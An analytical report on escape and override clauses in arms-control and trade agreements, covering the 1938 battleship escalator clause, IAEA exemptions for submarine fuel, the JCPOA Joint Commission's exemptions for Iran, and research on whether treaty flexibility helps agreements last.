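Britain, France and the United States suspected Japan of building oversized battleships but could not prove it. Japan had said it would keep its naval construction secret, and in 1936 foreign naval attachés in Tokyo already expected at least one ship of up to 50,000 tons, according to a telegram published by the Office of the Historian. On 5 February 1938 the three powers asked Japan about its plans, according to a chronology on ibiblio. *Time* wrote that they had heard of battleships of 46,000 tons. Within about a week Japan refused to give details, and officials in Washington took this as a challenge to an unlimited building race, according to *Details Refused* on Papers Past.

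American officials disagreed about what to do next. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* reports that the US Navy wanted to exceed the limits alone, to keep complete independence, while Davis wanted to act with Britain.

They also had a legal problem, because Article 25 required evidence of a Japanese ship above the limits. Secretary of State Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of one. He preferred Article 26 because he considered Japan's secrecy itself a change that affected American security. Hull seems to have read Article 26 as also covering the size of ships, though its text mentions only building programmes.

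Later that month, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull gave way and accepted Article 25. He proposed to say that Japan's refusal left the parties "no alternative" but to accept the reports about its ships, using Japan's silence in place of proof. He also warned that the United States might act alone if the talks dragged on.

The governments published their notes on 1 April. In its note, carried in Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, Britain cited the reports about Japan as its reason for departing from the limits and left the extent of the departure to the consultations. France declined to use the clause unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons. *Navy Strength* also reported a warning from Japanese naval circles that Japan would have to build bigger ships if others did. The Evening Post's *Japan Not Replying* (1938) reported that Japan did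 not intend to reply to the notes.

The three months of consultation then became an argument over whether to set a new limit at all. The United States wanted none because it did not know what Japan was building. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* describes the meeting of 12 April, at which the British pressed for any reasonable limit, even a high one. The French feared that without a limit the continental navies would start building larger ships, perhaps of other types as well. Britain had an extra reason to hurry because its separate naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union required it to tell them its plans.

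Britain preferred a maximum of 42,000 tons, according to Papers Past's *Size of Battleships*. On 3 May Hull offered 45,000 as the lowest figure the United States could accept, with guns staying at 16 inches. When the British asked again for less, Hull told his ambassador to give them a choice between 45,000 tons and no limit for any country. He added that British arguments were largely why the United States had agreed to any limit.

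On 30 June, about when the waiting period ended, the three governments signed a protocol setting a 45,000-ton limit. Britain signed a similar one with Germany the same day, as Hansard (1938), the record of the British Parliament, shows. The Soviet Union followed in July, according to the Timaru Herald's *Naval Policy* (1938). Italy joined the main protocol in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

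### What they built

Japan had laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, five months before the notes. The ship displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. The three powers had been right that Japan was over the limit, but they had greatly underestimated by how much, and their new maximum was still well below *Yamato*'s size. The Japanese navy's warning that others might force it to build larger ships also looks hollow, since Japan was already building them.

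The United States made the fullest use of the new limit. According to Papers Past, its plans for 45,000-ton battleships were nearly complete in August 1938, but President Roosevelt was expected to approve them only if he was satisfied that Japan was exceeding the old limit. The navy ordered the first *Iowa*-class ships in 1939. The four *South Dakota* battleships, designed earlier, stayed at 35,000 tons, although fitting protection against 16-inch shells within that limit made them cramped.

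Britain told the other naval powers that it would not build battleships over 40,000 tons for the present, and hoped the European ones would do the same. It began two ships of about that size in 1939 but never finished them. Larger battleships would have been difficult for Britain because its docks and budget were under strain, according to Navy General Board. Britain had the right to match American ships of 45,000 tons, but *Naval Expansion*, a 1938 commentary in the Wairarapa Times-Age, argued that it had no reason to, since nobody in Britain could imagine a war with America.

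### German submarines

The 1935 *Anglo German Naval Agreement* had a different kind of escalator clause. The agreement capped the German fleet at 35 per cent of the British fleet's tonnage, and Germany promised to keep to that ratio "in all circumstances". For submarines the cap was 45 per cent, but Germany could go up to 100 per cent if it decided that the situation made this necessary. It first had to notify Britain and discuss the matter in a friendly way, though Britain had no power to refuse.

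If Britain had owned the full 52,700 tons of submarines that the 1930 treaty allowed it, Germany could have had about 23,700 tons under the ordinary cap and about 29,000 more by using the clause. The clause did not raise the 35 per cent limit for the whole fleet, and the extra submarines counted towards it, so Germany would eventually have had to build fewer ships of other kinds.

In December 1938 Germany announced that it would build up to British strength in submarines. The British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, told the German ambassador that he would treat the talks as a test of German sincerity. The talks opened in Berlin on 30 December, and the Germans conceded so little that the British government concluded Germany did not want them to succeed.

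A month later Hitler gave first priority to a fleet plan with 249 submarines and ten battleships, which could not fit under the 35 per cent limit. Germany then stopped sharing shipbuilding information, and on 28 April 1939 Hitler denounced the agreement, citing Britain's guarantee to Poland. British and German experts had estimated that Germany couldn't reach the overall limit before 1942. Like the United Arab Emirates when it left OPEC, Germany gave up a cap that did not yet restrict its total tonnage.

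Britain learned from Germany's conduct in the required talks how little Germany valued the agreement. But the talks could not restrain a government that had already decided to build a much larger fleet.

### Did the clauses weaken the limits?

One view is that the clauses made the limits easy to abandon. The American position in 1938 supports this view. The United States relied on a clause meant to keep departures to a minimum, then asked for no limit at all. The increase also spread to countries outside the dispute. Japan's building was a problem in the Pacific, but Britain's linked agreements gave Germany, too, the right to build 45,000-ton battleships.

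The other view is that invoking the clauses only formalised a collapse that Japan had caused from outside. The order of events favours this view for the battleship limit. Japan ended the Washington treaty, refused the gun limit and laid down *Yamato* before anyone invoked Article 25. The British and American battleships designed before 1938 kept to 35,000 tons, which meant sacrificing guns or armour, so the limit still restrained the parties until they learned that Japan was no longer keeping to it. This view does not fit the German case, where a party to the agreement brought it down.

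It is harder to say what would have happened without Article 25. The United States was ready to act alone even with the clause available, so it would probably have built larger ships anyway, either by breaching the treaty or by persuading the others to end it. If so, the clause helped preserve a limit on ship size, because the consultation it required gave Britain and France three months to persuade the Americans to accept a new ceiling. That ceiling was high and lasted only until war broke out in September 1939, too short a time to tell whether it would have held.

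If the US Navy wanted 45,000-ton battleships before it had any reason to worry about Japan's, then Article 25 gave it a pretext. Design dates could help settle whether it did. Navy General Board describes sketches, apparently American, that started at just over 49,000 tons and were complete in early 1938, before the notes invoking the clause. But the designers may well have been responding to the same rumours as the diplomats, because the attachés in Tokyo had been expecting a 50,000-ton ship since 1936. Sketches from 1935 or earlier would be much stronger evidence of a pretext.

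Britain asked repeatedly in April and May 1938 for a sign that Japan would stay within 35,000 tons, according to Papers Past's *Britain's Reply*. Japan gave no assurance, and it could not have given an honest one because *Yamato* was already under construction. If Japan had given a credible assurance and the United States had built its larger ships anyway, the blame would fall mostly on the clause and those who used it.

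## How do nuclear limits treat exempt uses and special permissions?

Nuclear agreements exempt some military uses from inspection, and one agreement let a commission relax its caps. The standard inspection agreement lets a state without nuclear weapons remove uranium from inspection to fuel a submarine, although no state has completed the procedure. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a commission decided several times that certain material did not count towards Iran's limits, and at first kept those decisions secret. In the 1930s a naval power could respond to a rival's larger battleships by building its own, but states that have agreed not to have nuclear weapons cannot respond in kind. They therefore depend on knowing what happens to the exempt material.

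### Taking submarine fuel out of inspection

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids most of its members to make nuclear weapons. These members accept *safeguards*, the inspections and bookkeeping that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. But the treaty requires safeguards only on peaceful activities, so it doesn't require inspection of fuel used in military submarines. It doesn't ban that use either, because running a submarine involves no nuclear explosive. According to *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Rauf, 2025), Italy and Germany were the main countries to raise this point in the treaty talks. They then helped get paragraph 14 into the model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, negotiated from 1970 to 1972.

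Under paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model agreement, a state that wants to use nuclear material for a non-peaceful purpose other than weapons must first inform the agency. The state must make clear that the use won't break an earlier promise to keep that material for peaceful purposes, and that the state won't make weapons with it while safeguards are off. The state and the agency then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state must report the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material, and any exports of it. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

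The IAEA has to agree to each arrangement, but only to its timing, procedures and reporting. It must do so "as promptly as possible", and its agreement may not involve approval or classified knowledge of the military activity. The agency could probably withhold agreement to get better reports, but not because it thought a country should not have nuclear submarines. The text also refers to the state's "discretion" to use the material, which recalls the self-judging security exceptions in trade law.

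Paragraph 14 sets no limit on quantity, so an arrangement for submarine fuel has no ceiling. The same model agreement limits the small amounts that a state can exempt for other reasons. It weights them by how close they are to weapons material, and the weighted total may not exceed one kilogram. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts as its weight times its enrichment e, expressed as a fraction, and less enriched uranium counts as its weight times 5e². The allowance covers about 1.1 kg of uranium at 90 per cent, 5 kg at 20 per cent, or nearly 150 kg at 3.67 per cent.

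The paragraph also leaves open when the military activity begins. Safeguards stop "only while the nuclear material is in such an activity", which may or may not include making or storing the fuel. Under a narrow reading, inspectors could follow the uranium until it entered the submarine, while a broad reading might exempt a whole fuel factory from inspection. The ambiguity matters most for a country that makes its own fuel.

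Paragraph 14 also doesn't specify which body acts for the IAEA. It mentions only "the Agency", which could mean the Secretariat (the permanent staff under a Director General) or the Board of Governors (made up of member states). Other paragraphs give the Board specific powers, such as calling on a state to take urgent action or reporting that the IAEA cannot verify that no diversion has occurred. The state and the IAEA can take most disputes to binding arbitration, but a worried neighbouring state can't, because it isn't a party to the safeguards agreement.

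### The dispute over Australia's submarines

These gaps became important in September 2021, when Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a pact to help Australia acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. According to IAEA (2024), the three governments informed the Director General on 15 September, and he told the Board the next day that the agency would engage with them. The Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna told the Board that the three countries' agreement on naval propulsion entered into force in January 2025.

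China says the Board and all the IAEA's member states should decide how to monitor such fuel, instead of leaving it to technical talks between the agency and the country concerned. Its ambassador, Li Song, repeated this position on South Korea's plan in November 2026, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. He called the plan the second case, after AUKUS, of a transfer of nuclear material for non-peaceful purposes.

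The AUKUS partners reply in the FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), a British foreign ministry statement. They argue that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval propulsion and that the treaty allows transfers at any enrichment level if they are not for weapons and meet safeguards obligations. They also argue that the IAEA's Statute lets the agency negotiate directly and confidentially with a member, and they accuse China of using the Board's agenda for politics.

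The Director General, Rafael Grossi, has kept the negotiation with his staff while reporting on it to the Board. He has said that he will send the finished arrangement to the Board for "appropriate action". The AUKUS partners support this procedure, according to the UK government's *UK right of reply on behalf of AUKUS partners* (2025), and the European Union takes much the same view in its diplomatic service's *EU Statement on Agenda Item 11*. But "appropriate action" could mean that the Board approves, rejects or merely takes note of the arrangement.

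The partners have the better argument about who may negotiate, because paragraph 14 does not require every member state to agree first. China's proposal would also let a country's rivals hold up its application, a common weakness of permission rules. China's argument about the Board is stronger, because the arrangement will be a precedent for every later applicant and the text does not state that the staff alone may conclude it.

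Rauf's objections are independent of China's. He argues that once fuel leaves safeguards, inspectors lose "continuity of knowledge", meaning they can no longer trace it without a break, which creates a risk of diversion. He also thinks the exemption creates two tiers of inspection among states that made the same promise. The AUKUS partners answer that the IAEA will still be able to confirm that Australia has diverted no declared material, misused no declared facility and hidden no nuclear activity. The hard part of the negotiation is how inspectors could confirm this for fuel inside a submarine without learning military secrets. According to a statement by the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, the topics under negotiation include how to draw the zone within which inspectors account for material and how to design new facilities so that they are easier to inspect.

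Brazil is negotiating a similar arrangement for its own submarine programme. China's complaint about transfers from nuclear-armed states applies less to Brazil, which presents its programme as indigenous. The worry about fuel production applies more to Brazil than to Australia, which has committed not to enrich uranium, make nuclear fuel or reprocess used fuel, and so would have fewer places to divert material.

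Neither country had an arrangement by November 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* says that no country had ever concluded one, and that the IAEA publishes annual reports on both sets of talks. The Director General's fourth report on Australia came out in late 2025, and the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) said in March that consultations were continuing.

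South Korea also notified the IAEA in September 2026 that it wanted to start consultations under its own version of paragraph 14, and held the first technical meeting on 8 October, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). It plans to import uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent and make the fuel at home. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the United States would not trust Seoul with nuclear material if the talks with the IAEA went badly. The supplier may therefore be a stronger check than the paragraph itself for a country that has to import its uranium.

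Confidentiality has given critics of AUKUS an argument, but it is hard to say how much it has reduced confidence. The model agreement restricts what the IAEA may publish about a state, though the staff may give the Board specific information that it needs. China and the EU have received the same reports and drawn opposite conclusions, which suggests that alliances matter at least as much as missing information. A published arrangement would be a better test, since outsiders could then judge whether its reporting rules are adequate.

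### The caps on Iran

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States. The EU coordinated the deal, which included numerical caps as well as inspections. For 15 years, Iran could hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (the compound that centrifuges process as a gas), enriched to at most 3.67 per cent. Uranium in other chemical forms counted at the equivalent weight. World Nuclear News' *EU reiterates support for JCPoA, expresses concern* gives the cap as 202.8 kg, which is the weight of the uranium in 300 kg of the compound.

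Iran could also keep 130 tonnes of heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium and produce plutonium. The deal limited *hot cells*, the shielded chambers in which technicians handle radioactive material and could separate plutonium. According to EEAS's *NUCLEAR AGREEMENT*, the deal raised Iran's *breakout time* from about two months to at least a year. Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough material for one weapon if it abandoned its limits.

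A Joint Commission of all the participants, including Iran, handled implementation problems. Under the deal's annex on the Commission, which the EEAS publishes, it normally decided by consensus and kept its work confidential unless it chose otherwise. Any participant could therefore block an exemption, but the public might never learn that the Commission had granted one.

The deal explicitly empowered the Commission to grant permission on some points. Iran could operate hot cells larger than six cubic metres with the Commission's approval, and Iranian-made reactor fuel would not count towards the 300 kg cap if a technical group found that Iran could not readily convert it back into hexafluoride. No such provision covered uranium already in waste and pipework. In several decisions the Commission relied instead on its general authority to give guidance, and described the result as a "common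 understanding of the scope" of Iran's commitments. Guidance on what counts towards a cap can relax the cap without changing the number.

### What the Commission allowed

Sanctions relief was due on Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, if Iran had met its initial commitments. The Commission settled several difficulties in the weeks before.

Some permissions had tight conditions. Iran owned partly made fuel plates for a research reactor in Tehran. The plates contained uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent, and the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2015) required Iran to send them abroad but let them return in batches of at most 5 kg of uranium oxide. Iran could receive the next batch only after the IAEA had verified that Iran had turned the previous one into finished fuel and irradiated it, so Iran never had much of this material in usable form at once. Irradiation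 makes the uranium dangerous to handle and harder to recover.

On 14 January 2016 the JCPOA Joint Commission approved 19 hot or shielded cells above the size limit. Based on the dimensions in its *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016), they ranged from about 9 to 47 cubic metres each, and three of the largest were connected. Iran could use them only for medical and industrial isotopes and, in some cells, for examining irradiated material, with continuing IAEA verification.

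A second *Decision of the Joint Commission* (JCPOA Joint Commission, 2016), issued the same day, let Iran move its surplus heavy water abroad before it had found a buyer. Iran stored much of it in Oman. The decision in effect limited the cap to heavy water kept in Iran, rather than all the heavy water Iran owned. Iran still slightly exceeded the cap. According to AsiaNews' *Tehran sends heavy water surplus to Oman* (2016), its stock reached 130.1 tonnes in November 2016, the second excess that year, and it shipped more to Oman.

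The exemptions that caused the most trouble were for waste and laboratory residue. The Commission decided that low-enriched uranium in solid, liquid and sludge waste did not count towards the 300 kg limit. It also treated some laboratory residue enriched to nearly 20 per cent as unrecoverable.

A year later, the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2017) dealt with uranium stuck in a mothballed plant that had made uranium oxide powder. Iran had to run depleted uranium through the equipment until what came out was no more enriched than natural uranium. Whatever remained inside would then count as unrecoverable, as long as Iran built no facility to extract it within 15 years of Implementation Day. The cap also did not apply to the uranium during the flushing, for up to 120 days. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, warned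 in its *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran's Hold Up Material* that the mixing might be incomplete and that Iran could still recover the uranium if it built such a facility.

### Did the exemptions loosen the caps?

The same institute made the waste exemption public on 1 September 2016. In *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed*, Albright and Stricker (2016) reported that the Commission had secretly exempted the waste, the residue and the hot cells. An official told them that some of Iran's facilities would otherwise have missed the Implementation Day requirements. They called the heavy-water decision a loophole because the water in Oman stayed under Iran's control while Iran's plant produced at a rate of more than 25 tonnes a year, against an expected 16. They also feared that each exemption would become a precedent for the next, and noted that the Commission had just set up a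 group to consider the 100 to 200 kg of uranium in the powder plant.

The American government denied that anything had changed. Its spokesman John Kirby said that no exception let Iran hold a "useable" amount of material above the limits (State Department, 2016). The Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues to Comply with the Nuclear Deal* defended the Commission as a sensible way to resolve ambiguities negotiators could not have foreseen. On this view, uranium mixed into sludge is waste, and counting it would have delayed a deal that removed about 90 per cent of Iran's enriched stock.

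Albright and Stricker answered that a state rushing to build a weapon might put great effort into recovering material that normally seems worthless.

Albright and Stricker's reply to critics, *In Response to Reactions over our JCPOA Exemptions Paper*, cited a former IAEA safeguards official who estimated that the waste could hold more than 100 kg of low-enriched uranium. He based this on his direct experience with Iranian waste, mainly sludge and chemical traps at the enrichment plants. Albright and Stricker put the amount at roughly 1 per cent of the 16,000 kg that Iran had produced, which would be 160 kg, over half the cap. They described the estimate as preliminary.

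RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016) later gave a similar number for something different, reporting that Iran had held more than 100 kg of waste *containing* low-enriched uranium. If that is the weight of the waste, the uranium in it weighed less, perhaps far less. Neither side published a measurement that would settle the matter, so claims that the amount was trivial or large were about equally poorly supported.

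### How much sooner could a weapon be ready?

The effect of 160 kg can be estimated even though the true amount is unknown. Enrichment separates uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction, from the much commoner uranium-238. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. Turning a weight F of feed into P of product and W of leftover uranium takes

P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

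and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each.

The IAEA's usual measure for one weapon is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Iran's full permitted stock contained only about 7.4 kg, so Iran would have had to enrich a lot of natural uranium as well. Enriching both to 90 per cent would take about 4,400 separative work units, assuming the waste from the natural uranium still contained 0.3 per cent uranium-235. Arms Control Today's *Officials Differ on Iran Deal Reporting* says Iran was using 5,060 first-generation centrifuges. At about 0.9 units each per year, they would need roughly a year.

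With another 160 kg of hexafluoride at 3.67 per cent, the enrichment work needed falls to about 3,900 units, which shortens the year by about six weeks. This assumes that Iran could recover all the uranium from the waste at once and without loss, so the actual reduction would be smaller. The exemption could not have given Iran a weapon by itself, but a six-week reduction is not negligible, and several such exemptions would add up.

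The residue enriched to nearly 20 per cent matters more per kilogram, because more than nine-tenths of the enrichment work is already done. A tenth of a tonne of extra heavy water hardly matters, since Iran would still need a suitable reactor, months of operation and a way to separate the plutonium.

The danger from submarine fuel depends on how enriched it is and how soon anyone would notice a diversion. Rauf points out that the IAEA classes highly enriched uranium as "direct use material", which needs no further enrichment for a weapon. A country that diverted it would mainly have to extract it from the fuel and shape it. South Korea's planned fuel would still need further enrichment, and the country intends to import its enriched uranium. But a long gap in inspection could use up much of the warning time with either fuel.

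### Publication, and what became of the deal

The Commission's participants released the decisions on 23 December 2016, nearly a year after most of them took effect. The IAEA's *Communication dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* (2016) circulated eight documents to all member states. According to VOA's *IAEA Publishes Restricted Documents on Iran Nuclear Activities*, the EU's foreign policy chief called them mere clarifications in a covering letter that did not explain the timing. RFE/RL described the release as an attempt to dispel suspicions that Iran was cheating.

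Releasing some of the documents earlier would have helped the deal's defenders. For instance, Albright and Stricker had asked whether the IAEA regularly inspected the oversized hot cells, and the decision made continuing verification a condition of using them. Instead, officials avoided the word "exemption" in September. Senator Robert Menendez, a critic of the deal on the Foreign Relations Committee, told Reuters that nobody had briefed him, although Albright and Stricker reported that the administration had informed Congress confidentially.

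The Wisconsin Project's *The Real Problem with Iran's Nuclear Exemptions Is Secrecy* argued that the Commission could grant more important exemptions in future without the public knowing. Some experts thought secrecy was normal in arms control and feared that Iran might leave the deal if every problem became public. That is a reasonable argument for negotiating in private, but a weaker one for hiding the outcome. The decisions eventually became public, and Iran stayed in the deal.

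Even after publication, President Trump, who called the agreement the worst deal ever negotiated, withdrew the United States in 2018. There is little sign that the exemptions drove his decision, since his objections went much further, but the secrecy gave opponents an easy argument. Iran later stopped observing the caps, and by late 2020 it held 2,442.9 kg of low-enriched uranium, twelve times the limit and far more than any uranium hidden in the exempt waste.

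The UN and EU sanctions lifted under the 2015 deal are back in force, and American and Israeli strikes have heavily damaged Iran's main enrichment sites. In June 2026 the IAEA's Director General told the Board that the conflict was harming the safeguards system (IAEA, 2026). The United States and Iran were then preparing a memorandum that would start 60 days of talks on a lasting agreement, including the fate of Iran's enriched uranium. FDD's *Dilution Is Not the Solution* (2026), from a think tank that has long opposed the 2015 deal, objects to diluting the uranium inside Iran because Iran could keep it and enrich it again. Exporting the uranium has a precedent, since Iran shipped more than 11 tons to Russia under the deal, as To Vima notes.

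## What do comparisons across many agreements show?

Comparisons of many treaties show fairly well which ones contain an escape clause, or override, and when governments use it. They give much weaker evidence on whether the clause makes an agreement last longer. Researchers can't observe how the Iran deal would have fared without its exemptions, so they compare agreements that have a clause with agreements that lack one, and the two groups usually differ in other ways too.

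### How common escape clauses are

For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), which has the broadest sample, Koremenos drew 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security at random from the treaties that states have registered with the United Nations. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the book's first chapter, explains that one group of coders judged what problems each agreement had to solve, while a separate group recorded its clauses. This kept the first group from assuming that an agreement needed an escape clause because it had one.

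In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), Koremenos reports that 19 per cent of the agreements have an escape clause and 70 per cent have a withdrawal clause. Only 13 agreements have no escape clause, no withdrawal clause and no end date. In a sample of this size, the 19 per cent figure could be off by about five points either way by chance. Only about 44 agreements have an escape clause, so dividing them further, such as by subject, leaves small groups to compare.

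The share of agreements found to contain an escape depends heavily on what counts as one. Pelc's *Making and bending international rules* starts from the premise that all treaties include formal exceptions that let governments lawfully break the rules. Koremenos finds some kind of flexibility in 96 per cent of her sample. A definition that broad leaves hardly any treaties for comparison, so a study of flexibility's effects has to pick out a particular clause.

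Random sampling also gives every treaty equal weight. A two-page, year-long agreement on fighting locusts can count as much as the treaty behind the International Monetary Fund. Koremenos defends this because a small agreement may improve hundreds of thousands of lives while a nearly universal one changes very little. That is a good reason to use random sampling to study treaties in general, but numerical caps among rivals are probably a small part of the 234 agreements, and the averages may not describe them well.

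### Which problems they go with

Koremenos tests whether escape clauses appear more often when an agreement faces either of two problems. An *enforcement problem* exists when a party would gain by cheating while the others comply. *Uncertainty about the state of the world* means the parties can't predict the agreement's benefits. The coffee quotas had both, since exporters were tempted to oversell and nobody could predict the next frost. Her tests allow the effect of each problem to depend on whether the other is present.

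She concludes that states fit their clauses to their problems across all four subjects. Koremenos and Nau's study of 142 treaties supports this conclusion for withdrawal clauses. Helfer's survey of this research, *Flexibility in International Agreements*, reports their finding that treaties with an enforcement problem tend to require longer notice before a party leaves.

All of this explains why clauses exist but doesn't show what they do. *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law* (2016), another part of Koremenos's book, argues that uncertainty is a major reason why states go back on agreements, and that agreements designed to accommodate it should therefore be broken less often. This inference from the clauses' design has some support, because governments probably wouldn't bargain so hard over wording that made no difference. But negotiators can misjudge what a clause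 will do. For example, the coffee exporters who wrote a hardship waiver in 1962 did not plan for bumper crops to become a routine excuse for using it.

### Why a raw comparison misleads

In a hypothetical set of 200 agreements, half are fragile and half are sturdy. Without an escape clause, 40 per cent of the fragile agreements and 80 per cent of the sturdy ones last ten years. The clause raises both shares by ten percentage points. But negotiators know which agreements are fragile and put the clause mostly into those.

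| | With the clause | Without the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile agreements that last | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Sturdy agreements that last | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All agreements that last | 58 of 100 | 72 of 100 |

The clause lengthens the life of both kinds of agreement, but a researcher who looked only at the bottom row would conclude the opposite.

The error can also make a clause that has no effect look very helpful. Suppose such a clause is burdensome to use, so mainly committed states accept it. If 80 sturdy and 20 fragile agreements have the clause, 72 of those 100 last, compared with 48 of the 100 without it.

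The obvious remedy is to compare fragile agreements with other fragile ones, but that requires the information the negotiators had. Koremenos attempts this by coding the problems behind agreements. The coding covers broad features, such as a temptation to cheat, and would miss a foreign minister's private view that a partner will leave within three years.

Her main finding makes the difficulty worse, because the more carefully states tailor clauses to their problems, the less an agreement with a clause resembles one without. The effect would be easier to measure if drafters copied clauses from old treaties at random. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that states are more likely to sign environmental treaties whose withdrawal clauses resemble ones they already know, which is some sign of habit. Clauses adopted out of habit would allow a better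 test of their effects than clauses designed for the agreement, as long as the habit was unrelated to how fragile the agreement was.

Comparisons of existing treaties also leave out negotiations that failed. If some failed because one party wanted an escape clause and the others refused, the surviving agreements without a clause are the ones that didn't need it. *Selection issues in international cooperation data sets* (2016), an appendix to Koremenos's book, argues that critics sometimes overstate this problem, because a random sample of concluded agreements is the right one for a theory that concerns only those agreements. That argument works for questions about how states design the treaties they sign, but less well for the claim that an escape clause makes agreement possible, because the evidence for that claim would lie partly in the talks that failed.

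### What trade data add

Trade offers far more observations than any other field because governments set and publish tariffs on thousands of products. Many scholars had argued that being able to escape commitments makes governments more willing to join a trade agreement and to concede more once they have joined. They had little evidence for this when Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) tested it on GATT and the WTO in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*

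Antidumping duties are useful for such a test because only some countries have the law, investigators and lawyers needed to run a case. But those countries also tend to be richer and to trade more, which gives them other reasons to join and to promise low tariffs. Causation may also run the other way, since a government that has already decided to open its markets may then set up an antidumping office to protect itself. A difference in membership or tariffs between countries that can use the duties and those that can't therefore proves little until the researcher has accounted for both possibilities.

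Bown and Crowley (2013) avoid part of this problem by studying one country. They examined when the United States used antidumping duties and safeguards to exceed its promised tariff limits, which it did for 4 to 6 per cent of imported products. Every American industry operates under the same treaties, so differences between treaties can't explain why only some industries got protection.

According to VoxEU, an economics website, this test of Bagwell and Staiger's theory found that industries whose imports grew more unevenly were less likely to face new duties. It also found that factors from the theory mattered at least as much as the political factors economists usually study.

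More variable imports go with less protection. In the model, this is because the value of future cooperation rises with the square of the trade volume, as does the gain from cheating. A volume that is always 10 has an average square of 100, while one that alternates between 5 and 15 has an average square of 125. More future cooperation is therefore at stake in the industry with the variable volume, so a surge of a given size is less likely to tempt the government into protection.

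The result supports Bagwell and Staiger's account of when governments use an override. It doesn't show that the override preserved the trade system, because that would require a comparison with a system without an override.

### How governments use the clauses they have

Practice under GATT's safeguard clause departed from Rosendorff and Milner's model, in which using the clause brings a penalty. Pelc (2009), as summarised in Helfer's survey, found that safeguard measures grew in number while compensation and retaliation declined to a trivial role. Governments came to rely instead on requiring a country to show that it met certain conditions. Others could challenge its claim before the WTO, as they did when the United States put emergency tariffs on steel in 2002.

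This suggests that requiring proof can prevent abuse of an override clause without also requiring governments to give something up when they use it. But governments may have refrained from abusing the safeguard clause only because they had easier ways to restrict imports, such as antidumping duties.

The room to raise tariffs under WTO caps also varies widely. *How States Ration Flexibility* (2011) points out that some members could more than double their protection overnight, while others have almost no room. It treats tariffs, trade remedies such as antidumping, and exchange rates as substitutes for one another. A country may therefore rarely invoke an escape clause because it has plenty of room under its caps, rather than because it is unusually restrained.

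Koremenos disagrees that flexibility provisions are generally substitutes for one another, and argues that each solves a different problem. Both views can be right, because diplomats may draft a withdrawal clause and an escape clause for different purposes, while a minister who needs to protect a steelworks this year will use whichever is easiest. A study that counts only one way of escaping an obligation can therefore miss much of what governments are doing.

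Human rights treaties let governments suspend some rights in an emergency, and studies show that different kinds of government use this power differently. Helfer, Hafner-Burton and Fariss examined suspensions from 1976 to 2007 and found that stable democracies with strong courts and attentive voters were the most likely to suspend rights formally. These democracies usually specified which rights they were suspending and for how long. Other governments that formally suspended rights generally did not specify which ones, and kept the suspensions going for years. Neumayer found that autocracies violated more rights during declared emergencies, including rights that the treaties never allow governments to suspend, but he found no such increase in democracies.

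Neither study shows that the clause caused the abuse, because an emergency that leads an autocrat to declare a suspension may also lead him to arrest opponents. But both give reason not to judge a clause by its average user. If the governments that file the paperwork are mostly conscientious, the record will look good regardless of what other governments do.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

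Much of this research measures how states design clauses and how often they use them. The case for an override depends on other outcomes, namely whether it leads more states to join, allows a stricter cap, improves compliance, or helps the agreement survive. A clause could easily do well on one of these and badly on another, for example by attracting members who then exceed the cap every year.

| Outcome | What researchers have examined | What can mislead them |
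|---|---|---|
| Joining | Membership of the trade system (Kucik and Reinhardt); signing of environmental treaties | States with access to the clause may have joined anyway |
| Strictness of the cap | Promised and actual tariffs in trade (Kucik and Reinhardt) | A strict cap with many exceptions may restrain no more than a loose one |
| Compliance | Rights violations during emergencies (Neumayer) | The clause turns some breaches into lawful acts |
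| Survival | Counts of withdrawals from treaties (Helfer) | Leaving an old treaty may be part of joining a newer one |

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* argues that relatively long notice periods for withdrawal make states more willing to sign environmental treaties, even though they slow each state's own exit. A likely reason is that the notice period also binds everyone else, so a country that plans to close its factories knows that its neighbours can't back out next month. Drafters of an override face the same trade-off, since each party gains an exception for itself but must accept everyone else's.

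Compliance can mislead as a measure because an override permits some of what would otherwise be breaches. For example, states might exceed a cap ten times a year, always in breach. After the parties add an override, states might exceed it twelve times a year, eight of them with permission. Breaches would have fallen from ten to four, so compliance would have improved, but total output above the cap may well have risen. If the cap exists to prevent harm, that output matters more than the number of breaches.

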